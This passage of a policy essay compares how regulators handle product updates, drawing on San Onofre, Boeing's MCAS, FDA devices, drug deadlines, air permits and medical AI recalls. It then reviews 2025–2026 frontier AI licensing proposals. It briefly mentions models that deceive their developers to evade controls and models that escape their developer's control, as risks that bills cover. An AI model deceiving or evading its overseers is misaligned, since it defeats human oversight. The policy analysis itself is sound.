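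The NRC disagreed with Friends of the Earth. Its *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, issued in October 2015, concluded that Edison hadn't needed an amendment to replace the generators. The NRC found one minor violation, because Edison had changed a method of stress analysis without properly documenting why this didn't require approval.

Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015) defended 10 CFR 50.59 in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*. They were senior NRC officials, so they were partly judging their own agency. They traced the damage to a design error that had made conditions inside the generators harsher than expected. In their view, 10 CFR 50.59 determines only whether the NRC must review a change. Edison broke a separate rule, which requires the operator to verify the design beforehand.

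This is a reasonable reading of the law, but it shows a weakness in the boundary, because an operator that has made a mistake in its design calculations can apply all eight criteria honestly and get the wrong answer. There is fairly little evidence that Edison misapplied the rule. The stronger criticism is that the rule allowed a very large change based on calculations that nobody had checked well enough.

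A regulator could avoid depending on those calculations by also requiring review of changes with certain visible features, such as a new design for a major component. The NRC moved partway towards this when Dapas and colleagues planned to update inspection procedures to flag major modifications that technical experts might need to examine before the plant restarts.

San Onofre also had a problem with baselines. Dapas and colleagues found a misleading sentence in the industry guidance that the NRC had endorsed. An operator could read it as permission to compare a revised method of analysis with the previous revision, even if the safety report still specified an older one. The same mistake lets software get worse through a series of small losses. The safety report wasn't a reliable baseline either, because it didn't reflect many of the changes Edison had made to the old steam generators over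 25 years. The Inspector General checked 21 recent updates to such reports from various plants and found that the NRC had reviewed only five within its own 90-day limit.

In July 2026, the NRC proposed giving operators more freedom under 10 CFR 50.59. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes two changes. Operators could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase in risk is minimal. They could also change some methods of analysis without NRC review if they adopted an acceptable programme for testing those methods and measuring their uncertainty. The second change would reward operators for building safety infrastructure, as precertification was supposed to. But San Onofre's calculations were wrong, so the safety benefit depends on whether the NRC checks that these programmes catch errors.

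### Would reviewing every change have helped?

Supporters of both regimes can fairly reply that the regimes handle a huge number of routine changes. If an NRC reviewer spent 40 hours on each of the 49,000 screenings and evaluations, the agency would need more than 1,000 extra full-time staff, most of them looking at trivial changes. Reviewers also miss problems. In 2009, NRC inspectors examined Edison's steam generator evaluation, one of 35 items they had selected, and found nothing wrong with it.

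The regulator could instead review only the roughly 500 full evaluations a year, a group that included the San Onofre generators. This would take about 11 people if each review took 40 hours, or about 110 if each took 400. The 2009 inspection is weak evidence of how well full review would work, because the inspectors were sampling paperwork to see whether Edison had followed the rule, and weren't looking for design flaws.

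The number of routine changes also does not measure how safe they were. To judge their safety, the NRC would need to know how many later caused trouble, and how many of those a reviewer would have stopped. It could review a random sample of changes in depth before operators make them, and count the serious errors.

The two failures call for different remedies. Disclosure would have helped most with MCAS, because people at Boeing knew about the simulator test and the FAA didn't. A stricter boundary would have given the FAA more reason to ask questions, but the agency might still have approved the software if nobody had told it about the 10 seconds. At San Onofre, nobody seems to have recognised the design error, so Edison had nothing to disclose. An independent check of the design was the best chance of finding the error.

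Stronger penalties might have made Boeing's managers take internal warnings more seriously, and earlier action by the FAA could have prevented the second crash. At San Onofre, stronger penalties would probably have done little, because even the prospect of losing both reactors hadn't led Edison to find the design error. Edison did lose both, although the NRC rated the design violation at Unit 3 as having only low to moderate safety significance.

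### Liability and safe harbours

If a firm has to pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to look for faults that the regulator hasn't thought of. Suppose an extra test would cost the X-ray firm $100,000 and cut the chance of a dangerous fault in an update from 2% to 0.5%. If such a fault would cause $10 million of harm, the test reduces expected harm by $150,000. A firm liable for all of that harm will run the test even if its change plan doesn't require it.

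In practice, firms often pay late and for only part of the harm. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Of that, $243.6 million was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. Contracts can also limit liability. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which made the San Onofre generators, was the company best placed to find their design error, but it had relatively little to lose from it because its contract capped what it owed. Edison sought more than $7 billion from Mitsubishi, but in 2017 an arbitration tribunal awarded it about $125 million because of the cap.

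Liability is weakest for disasters that cost more than the firm is worth. A firm with $20 million in assets has no more to lose from causing $500 million of harm than from causing $20 million. Compulsory insurance can help if the insurer checks the firm's safety work and charges careless firms more.

A safe harbour protects a firm from liability or penalties if it meets certain conditions. American medical device law already has something close to one. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has gone through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route. Makers have much less protection for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, in which the FDA compares a device with an older one, because the Court ruled in 1996 that this comparison wasn't a full safety review.

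A safe harbour can encourage firms to join a regime and meet its conditions, but it removes the reason to do more. If the X-ray firm were immune from claims as long as it followed its change plan, the extra test would save it nothing, so it would not spend the $100,000. Halving its liability would have the same effect, because the test would then save it only $75,000.

This is a particular problem for advance approval, because the regulator sets the conditions before anyone has seen the update. The X-ray firm could follow its plan exactly, learn of the chest-tube fault a month later, and still be protected. The safe harbour should therefore end once the firm knows about a fault, or would have known with reasonable monitoring, and fails to act. Even then, the firm would have less reason to run tests beyond the plan before release, so there is a good case for not protecting it from patients'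 claims at all.

It makes more sense to protect firms that report problems. American pilots can report unintentional violations to a system run by NASA, and if they do so within 10 days, the FAA generally won't fine them or suspend their licences. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and it doesn't stop injured people from suing. A similar rule for updates would address the problem in Figueroa and colleagues' model, where firms avoid investigating harm because discovering it brings a fine. The X-ray firm could report the chest-tube fault without risking a penalty for doing so, but it would still be liable to any patient the fault had injured.

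## Measuring the effect on safety

A regulator that monitors firms closely already has much of the data it needs to find out whether advance approval makes products safer. It has to decide what else to record and start recording it before it lets any firm skip review.

### What to collect

Supporters of advance approval expect firms to spend more on testing and monitoring before they qualify. An evaluator therefore needs each firm's safety budget and staff numbers starting at least two years before it applies, because figures that start on the day of certification would miss the increase. The regulator should also decide who counts as safety staff, because a firm that used its own definition could double its reported safety team by giving some of its programmers a new job title.

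The evaluator also needs the number of dangerous failures per update and per year, since one can fall while the other rises. For each failure, the firm should record how many people were harmed and how badly, and how long the firm took to notice the fault, correct it and install the correction. *From model failure to system harm* proposes that incident reports on medical AI name the software version, the affected group of patients and, where possible, how often the product was used. The evaluator needs the usage figure to tell whether 20 failures came from a thousand scans or a million.

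Market shares help show whether firms compete over safety. If firms do, those with fewer failures should gain customers in the following years. But a certified firm may gain customers simply because its new features arrive sooner, so the evaluator should compare certified firms with good safety records to certified firms with bad ones. The evaluator should also count the small firms that enter the market and the share of them that qualify, because the cost of qualifying may keep careful newcomers out.

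The regulator needs the same data from certified and uncertified firms to compare them. Uncertified firms get nothing in return for the paperwork, so the regulator will probably need a legal power to demand their data.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a regulator certifies one group of firms and compares it with a similar group that still goes through ordinary review.

| | Certified firms, before | Certified firms, after | Other firms, before | Other firms, after |
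|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures per 100 updates | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Updates per year | 100 | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Dangerous failures per year | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Failures fell by 2 per 100 updates at the certified firms and by 1 per 100 at the other firms. The drop at the other firms, perhaps due to better testing tools across the industry, can't be attributed to certification. The estimated effect of certification is the difference between the two changes, or −1 failure per 100 updates. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

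The same method gives the opposite answer when applied to failures per year. Failures rose from 4 to 6 at the certified firms and fell from 4 to 3 at the others, so certification added 3 failures a year. If the certified firms had kept to 100 updates and improved only as much as the others, they would have had 3 failures instead of 6. With twice as many failures, they would have to fix each fault in less than half the time to reduce the total time users are exposed.

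An evaluator with only one year of data before certification and one year after should not publish either estimate as a finding, because the 95% confidence interval for the effect per 100 updates runs from about −7.6 to +5.6. The evaluator would need more than forty times as many updates to distinguish an effect of −1 from chance.

### What can distort the comparison

Better firms tend to apply for certification first. Comparing changes in safety instead of levels removes any constant advantage these firms have, but if they were already improving when they applied, certification will look effective even if it had no effect. If more firms qualify than the regulator can admit at once, it can choose the first group by lottery and compare those firms with the ones still waiting. The study that found funding gains from the UK's fintech sandbox made a similar comparison between firms admitted in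 earlier and later rounds, though the order wasn't set by lottery.

A lottery among qualified firms can measure what firms do with permission once they have it. It can't measure whether the prospect of permission made them invest, because every firm in the draw has already done whatever it takes to qualify. To measure the effect on investment, the regulator could open the regime to some types of product first, chosen at random, and compare all the firms making those products with firms making other types. This also keeps rivals of certified firms out of the comparison group. If those rivals were included and neglected safety to keep up, certification would look better than it is.

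Better monitoring can hide an improvement in safety. Suppose firms had 8 dangerous failures per 100 updates before certification and noticed half of them, so they recorded 4. After certification they have 5 and notice 80%, so they still record 4. A firm that cut its monitoring would record fewer failures even if its products were no safer. An outside laboratory that runs the same tests on every firm's versions would avoid this problem, at least for the faults its tests can find. The evaluator can also look separately at failures that come to light whether or not the firm is monitoring, such as fatal ones.

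Rare disasters are the hardest to measure, for the same reason that a small sandbox trial can miss serious harm. If one update in 10,000 causes a disaster, a three-year trial with 300 updates a year has about a 91% chance of ending without one. If the new regime doubles the risk, the chance is still about 84%. Near misses provide more data, but they are a good guide only if they have the same causes as disasters. The regulator could also run drills, planting a faulty version in a test system and timing how long the firm takes to find it and roll it back.

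No regulator appears to have run an evaluation that deals with all of this. The closest evidence comes from factories, older medical devices, drugs and recalls of medical AI.

### Factories that could change without asking

American factories often need a permit before they install or alter equipment that pollutes the air. From 1993, state and local authorities tried permits that approved whole categories of changes in advance. A factory with such a permit could make those changes without a new review if it kept a log, usually notified the authority, and kept the whole site's emissions below a limit. EPA's *Evaluation of Implementation Experiences with Innovative Air Permits* (2014), which draws on site visits from around 2001, directly examines advance approval under six of these permits.

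Intel's semiconductor plant in Oregon made about 150 to 200 changes a year under its permit. Its emissions of volatile organic compounds, mostly solvent fumes, fell from 190 tons a year to 56 while production rose. DaimlerChrysler's fell from 1,165 tons to 776, although the evaluation's summary gives the starting figure as 1,400. Lasco, which makes bathtubs, cut emissions per unit of production by about 32%, and Imation, which made computer disks, reported a cut of about 11%. Saturn, a carmaker, had used its permit for only 13 months, which was too short to show a trend.

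Emissions fell most at 3M's tape plant in Minnesota, from 4,300 tons to 700. But 3M had already voluntarily cut the plant's emissions from about 10,600 tons in 1988 to 4,300 in 1991, two years before it got the permit. Nearly two-thirds of the total fall since 1988 came before the permit, and lower production explains part of the rest. The review had no comparison group, and the EPA chose the permits partly by whether the companies were likely to cooperate. The EPA had also helped develop this kind of permit, so it was partly reviewing its own work.

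Even so, these permits provide some of the best evidence for the hopeful prediction. Lasco tested its emissions while preparing its application, then voluntarily cut them by about 100 tons a year before it had the permit, as supporters of advance approval would expect. It later installed pollution controls so that it could produce more without exceeding its limit. The permits were a valuable reward, since companies told the EPA that delaying a project by a few days could cost several million dollars.

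The limit on total emissions may explain more of the cuts in emissions than the advance approval does. The limit applied to the whole year, so a factory that made 200 changes was allowed to emit no more than one that made none. This prevents the problem in the worked comparison, where each update got safer but the yearly total got worse. Lasco emitted 244.5 tons in 1998 under a limit of 249, and its managers said the limit gave them a strong reason to cut emissions. At 3M the limit was six times what the plant eventually emitted, so something else must have caused the later cuts there.

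Companies also worried that the authorities would base each company's next limit on its recent emissions. A firm that cut pollution would then get a stricter limit than one that hadn't. A software regulator would create the same problem if it tightened each firm's safety targets to match that firm's latest results.

The EPA later covered advance approval in a national rule, *Operating Permit Programs; Flexible Air Permitting Rule* (2009). But ENR's *EPA Halts Flexible Permits That Don't Meet Clean Air Act Requirements* reports that the agency rejected a Texas programme because it let companies pool several units under one limit and so avoid federal requirements for individual sources. A combined limit can hide a dangerous unit, much as the X-ray program's overall accuracy hid its failures in patients with chest tubes.

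Software regulators would find this model hard to copy because dangerous faults are much harder to measure than solvent fumes. 3M had to calculate its emissions within 41 hours of the end of each day, but nobody can count software faults that haven't been discovered.

### Medical devices with lighter review

The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device into a lower risk class. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared device types that moved with similar types that didn't. Twelve types moved from Class III, where makers need premarket approval, to Class II, where most need only a 510(k) clearance. A larger group moved, mostly in 1996 and 1998, from Class II to Class I, where makers generally just register.

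These moves are evidence about the effect of lighter review in general, because the FDA relaxed the rules for every maker of a device type, and no firm had to build safety infrastructure to benefit.

Lighter review brought in many more products and firms. Before a device type moved from Class III to Class II, firms submitted about one new device of that type a year. Afterwards, they submitted about three more a year. A firm new to the FDA entered a typical category about once every 14 years before the move and about once every two years after it. Submissions rose by roughly 850% among the firms with the least experience of FDA review and by 50% among those with the most. This suggests that heavy review had protected experienced firms from competition.

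The safety results for that group are less reassuring than the paper's abstract, which states that severe adverse events did not increase. Before the move, each device type had about one reported hospitalisation every four years. Rogers estimated an increase of about three a year afterwards with each of three comparison groups, but it was statistically significant with only one. The increase may reflect more patients using the devices, but Rogers could link only three of the twelve types to data on medical procedures, too few to check this. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, described the adverse-event results in an earlier version of the paper as mixed in sign and somewhat noisy.

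Devices that moved from Class II to Class I seem to have become safer. Rogers estimates that hospitalisations were 61% to 71% lower than they would otherwise have been. The estimate reflects a smaller rise in reports than in the comparison group, not a fall from their old level, which was close to zero. Manufacturers' reports entered the FDA's database in 1996, when many of the devices moved, and Rogers accepts that this probably exaggerates the early effect. But serious reports from other sources fell too, and from about the seventh year the devices had roughly half as many recalls as the comparison group.

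Rogers attributes the improvement to liability. In the 1990s, makers of Class II devices could often cite their FDA clearance as a defence in court, but they lost this defence when their devices moved to Class I. Larger firms, which had more to lose in court, improved more than small ones that could escape large claims through bankruptcy.

In 2015, the FDA moved more than 200 further types of device from Class II to Class I. This is a useful test because court decisions had already removed most of firms' protection from liability, so the move reduced review without adding liability. The number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years, but Rogers found no significant change in hospitalisations, deaths or recalls.

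The 2015 result favours the sceptical view that lighter review brings more products without making them safer. It gives little support to the fear that safety gets worse, at least for simple devices. The 1990s result favours relaxing review when firms become more exposed to lawsuits at the same time. A regime that combined faster updates with legal immunity would instead make firms less exposed.

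The effect also seems to depend on how long a type of device has been in use. Rogers estimates that lighter review stops making safety worse once a device type is about 30 years old for moves from Class III to Class II, and about 63 years old for moves from Class II to Class I. These ages are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to scattered results. But the oldest device on the FDA's list of medical AI dates from 1995, and most are far younger.

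### Drug reviews against a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and Congress has set deadlines for the agency's reviews. The deadlines later became 10 months for a standard application and 6 months for a priority one, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker examined whether the FDA's review deadlines had affected drug safety. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives their main numbers. Of 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004, the FDA approved 97 within two months of the deadline. About 14% of those later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the other 216. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) also found that approvals clustered just before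 deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts.

The percentages in the 2008 study represent only about 20 drugs with severe problems. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and be more dangerous regardless of when the FDA approves them. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency disputed the finding and was preparing a rebuttal. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that safety might improve if the FDA had more flexibility and its resources grew more steadily.

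This evidence is only about the speed of the regulator's decisions. The companies did nothing to earn faster decisions, so it can't show whether they would invest to earn them. It supports the sceptic to the extent that hurrying a decision seems to make it worse. That is a concern for regimes that promise certified firms a quick review, and for the maximum assessment times that the European Commission wants to set for notified bodies. It matters less for change plans, because the regulator can take its time over the plan and doesn't review the updates.

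### Recalls of medical AI

Studies of AI device recalls cover the right kind of product but don't test advance approval, because nearly all the devices went through ordinary 510(k) review. The studies mainly show what happens when that review accepts thin evidence.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that firms had recalled 60 of 950 devices, some several times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, which made about half of the devices but accounted for 92% of recalls.

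Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. That would fit the sceptic's view that speed harms safety, but the analysis didn't adjust for how widely hospitals used each device. A large company has more customers to find faults in its products and probably more staff to handle complaints, so it may recall more products even if they are no worse.

The link between clinical evidence and recalls looks weaker in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Firms had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, including 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap shrank when the researchers accounted for other differences. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one,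 and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost entirely. Software sold as part of a physical device had a much higher recall risk than software sold alone, which may explain some of the original gap.

Few firms blame their recalls on updates. Chen, Teng and colleagues sorted 162 recalls by cause in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (2025). Software design accounted for 68, while changes to software design and poor control of software changes together accounted for 7. Firms were still investigating another 37. If most dangerous faults are there from the start, like the chest-tube fault, faster repairs could help patients a lot. But these firms needed a new clearance for many significant changes, so review may have stopped some bad updates and discouraged firms from attempting others. The figures can't show how many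 recalls updates would cause if firms released ten times as many updates.

A direct test would compare devices that have change plans with similar devices that don't, but too few devices have plans so far. The largest count found 43, which would produce only two or three recalls at rates like those in these studies. Researchers would need about 750 devices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share recalled from 6% to 3%. They would also need to count faults that firms fix with a routine update and never label as a recall, which Lee and colleagues had to leave out. Under a change plan, a firm could fix many more faults that way, so its recalls could fall even if its products were no safer.

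## What frontier AI licensing proposals say about updates

No American law yet requires an AI developer to get permission before it releases a model. Since June 2026, the federal government has held some models back anyway, and members of Congress have drafted several bills that would replace this improvised practice with rules. Most of the proposals cover a model's first release in much more detail than its updates.

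Suppose a developer has three updates ready for a model it already sells: further training that makes the model much better at biology, a tool that lets it control a web browser without new training, and a fix for a loophole that users have been exploiting to get help with cyberattacks. A good update rule would make the developer wait for a review of the biology training, probably require a check of the browser access, and let the loophole fix go out the same day.

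### The idea since 2023

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models at the time. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in which an independent body would license the developers of advanced general-purpose models. To keep a licence, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents.

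That same year, Anderljung and colleagues also wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments when they learned something important about a model after release. But none of these early proposals set a test for which updates need new permission.

Later designs were more detailed. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) would require the largest AI projects to get approval before a large training run and again before deployment, with monitoring afterwards. This is close to how the FDA treats high-risk devices, and it raises the same difficulty with updates. Someone has to decide whether the biology training counts as a new training run, a new deployment or neither. If the approval covers all later versions of the model, a developer can get a modest model approved and add the dangerous abilities afterwards.

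In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest regulating the developer instead of the model, with rules that apply to firms that spend very large amounts on AI research. The regulator would have less need to decide which updates trigger a review, because the duties concern how the firm works all year round. The design resembles precertification and shares the limit the FDA found in its pilot, so someone also has to test the models.

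Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes private certifiers that the government authorises and oversees. Certification is voluntary and protects developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competing certifiers could probably revise their rules for updates faster than a legislature. But the reward for certification is legal protection rather than faster updates, so a certified developer has little reason to do more than the certifier requires. Certifiers also need developers' business, which gives them a reason to require less. The government's power to withdraw a certifier's authorisation is the main check on this.

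By 2026, CSIS found an emerging consensus around a milder approach than licensing, in which developers write and publish safety frameworks that explain how they assess and limit the most severe risks.

### Permission without a statute

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the model's cyber capabilities unprecedented. The administration had mostly dismissed such risks until then, but its attitude changed quickly. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would review them. An executive order on AI security followed, which also relied on voluntary cooperation. Scientific American describes the order as a major shift from a more laissez-faire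 approach.

The government then went further than the order. In June, it effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports regulation. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. In August, ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

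A developer that hasn't seen the approval criteria can't plan around them or easily earn approval by being safer. Suppose that releasing a major update on time is worth $400 million and that better safety work would cost $100 million. If a published test means that this work raises the chance of prompt approval from 60% to 95%, the work is worth $140 million and the developer pays for it. If officials decide case by case, the same work might raise the chance only from 60% to 65%, which makes it worth $20 million, and the developer may gain more by hiring lobbyists.

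On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The accord at first contained no dates. On 3 December, the companies agreed to set up internal safety monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

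Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report noting that the accord is nonbinding. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, and because the accord doesn't license anything, a careless company has no permission to lose. Still, an auditor who stays with a company through many releases could find problems that a single check before launch would miss.

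### States let developers define a big change

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law. California's SB 53, from September 2025, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but it requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides what counts as one.

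Two developers could therefore give their models the same browser access and legally reach different conclusions about whether the change is a substantial modification. Makers in the EU's device transition apply a test written by the authorities, whereas California developers write their own, and one that chooses a strict test has to publish more reports than a rival with a lenient one. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will have consequences elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Adopting a common definition of a substantial modification would be one of the more useful choices.

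The stakes are lower than under a licence, because the developer only has to publish a report and doesn't need approval. It can release the loophole fix at once. It can also release the biology update at once, with a report that describes the added risk, if it complies with its own framework. The state can seek fines if the developer breaks the law, but it has no licence to revoke.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI treats the three state laws as sharing common requirements and proposes that Congress build on them in a federal law. ARI points out that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. A safer developer benefits only if customers, investors or employees reward it after reading the reports, and they can't easily compare reports if each developer decides when to write one.

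### Three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft's incident reporting rules, unlike those in the state laws, didn't cover models that deceive their developers to evade controls. The version introduced in July covers some of these cases.

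Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced that version as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting both the original training and any later substantial modification. Their developers would have to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. A new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write the criteria for a substantial modification.

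Congress would leave the most important question about updates to a regulator. That is probably sensible, because a regulator can revise a rule more easily than Congress can amend a statute. The rule's effect would depend heavily on whether it is based on computing power or on what the model can do. Further training in biology might use very little computing power compared with the original training run. Giving a model access to a browser uses none for training, but it could let a model that previously only gave advice act by itself.

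The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed private verifier with continuous access to their records. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It couldn't stop a release, but if it found a present or impending catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce.

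The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew a final order. Each order would have to list the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. This requirement is the closest the bill comes to rewarding safety infrastructure. If a suspended model earns $10 million a day, a developer that can find and fix the fault in 10 days instead of 40 saves $300 million. But the reward comes only after something has gone badly wrong. The summary lists no lighter duties or faster treatment for a developer with a good record, and it is unclear from the summary whether an order against one version of a model would also cover the next.

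Trahan has since revised the bill. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it still relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards, but it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December, is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and private verifiers would do the assessments. Hashim and colleagues don't discuss how the bill treats later versions, but this matters more than it does under the FRONTIER Act, because the developer would have to wait for permission. If approval took 60 days and the loophole fix counted as a new version, users would have the version with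 the loophole for another 60 days. The FDA's rules create the same problem for repairs to medical software.

The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. The sponsors released an outline on 19 November and have since circulated a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

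Putting government evaluators inside the company addresses one of the failures in the Boeing case, where the FAA's representatives were Boeing employees and didn't pass on what they knew. Government staff would have less to fear from the company's managers. But they would still need to be told about the important tests, and after a few years they might come to share the company's point of view.

Unlike the other bills, the draft would also let CAISI require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. A developer can get around a rule about large updates by splitting one into ten small ones, but a limit on total growth over a year would still apply. The yearly emissions caps in the flexible air permits worked similarly. Capability is much harder to measure than emissions, though, and a developer that expected to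 reach the limit would have a reason to choose tests on which its models improve slowly.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, though the Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. A developer that released one significant update a month would release 18 before the ordinary rules applied.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Three years after publishing their framework, Blumenthal and Hawley were still pressing for a vote on an AI bill of their own (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

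### What the developers propose

OpenAI no longer calls for licensing. Under its June 2026 blueprint, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend precautions, but it couldn't block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

In its blueprint, OpenAI says it wants clear thresholds for deciding when a later version needs another evaluation, so that developers can keep releasing improvements in small steps. It doesn't suggest what the thresholds should be. They would have to apply to the total improvement since the last evaluated version, or a developer could stay below them by releasing many small updates.

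CAISI would also have a statutory deadline. If it missed the deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the requirement would then cover only as many models as CAISI could evaluate. If CAISI could finish 12 evaluations a year and five developers each submitted four versions that needed one, eight of the 20 would be released unevaluated, and developers could raise that number by submitting more versions. But a fixed deadline would at least tell a developer the longest it could wait, which it doesn't know under the White House's current practice.

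Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI can't refuse a release, so a safer developer doesn't get to market sooner than a careless one that waits for the same evaluation. OpenAI relies on disclosure and liability to give the safer developer an advantage, and it opposes blanket protection from liability for severe harm. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the plan states this opposition only as a principle, and thinks the rest of the regime depends on turning it into a workable standard.

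In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

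Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

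The evaluators could certify themselves without a licence or any standards to meet. Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. How well periodic evaluations work depends heavily on what happens between them. If an evaluator visits once a year and the developer releases an update every two weeks, about 25 updates go out between visits.

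Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies" that it had advocated since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs accepted that the language overriding state laws was not precise enough, and the company said it would revise the bill. Stanciuc (2026) also reports this in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim thinks the draft improves on the July FRONTIER Act in some parts, including the provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

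### Lighter duties in the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to an advance approval scheme than any of the American texts does. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for such models, which are separate from the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models, which could cause harm on a very large scale.

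A developer that signs the code has to assess a model's risks before selling it in the EU, decide whether they are acceptable, and send a report to the European Commission's AI Office. It must update the report when something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risks. Further training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use can all do this. The code therefore covers both the biology training and the browser access, and the developer has to finish updating its report before releasing such changes. It can presumably release the loophole fix straight away, because closing a loophole doesn't weaken the case that the model is safe.

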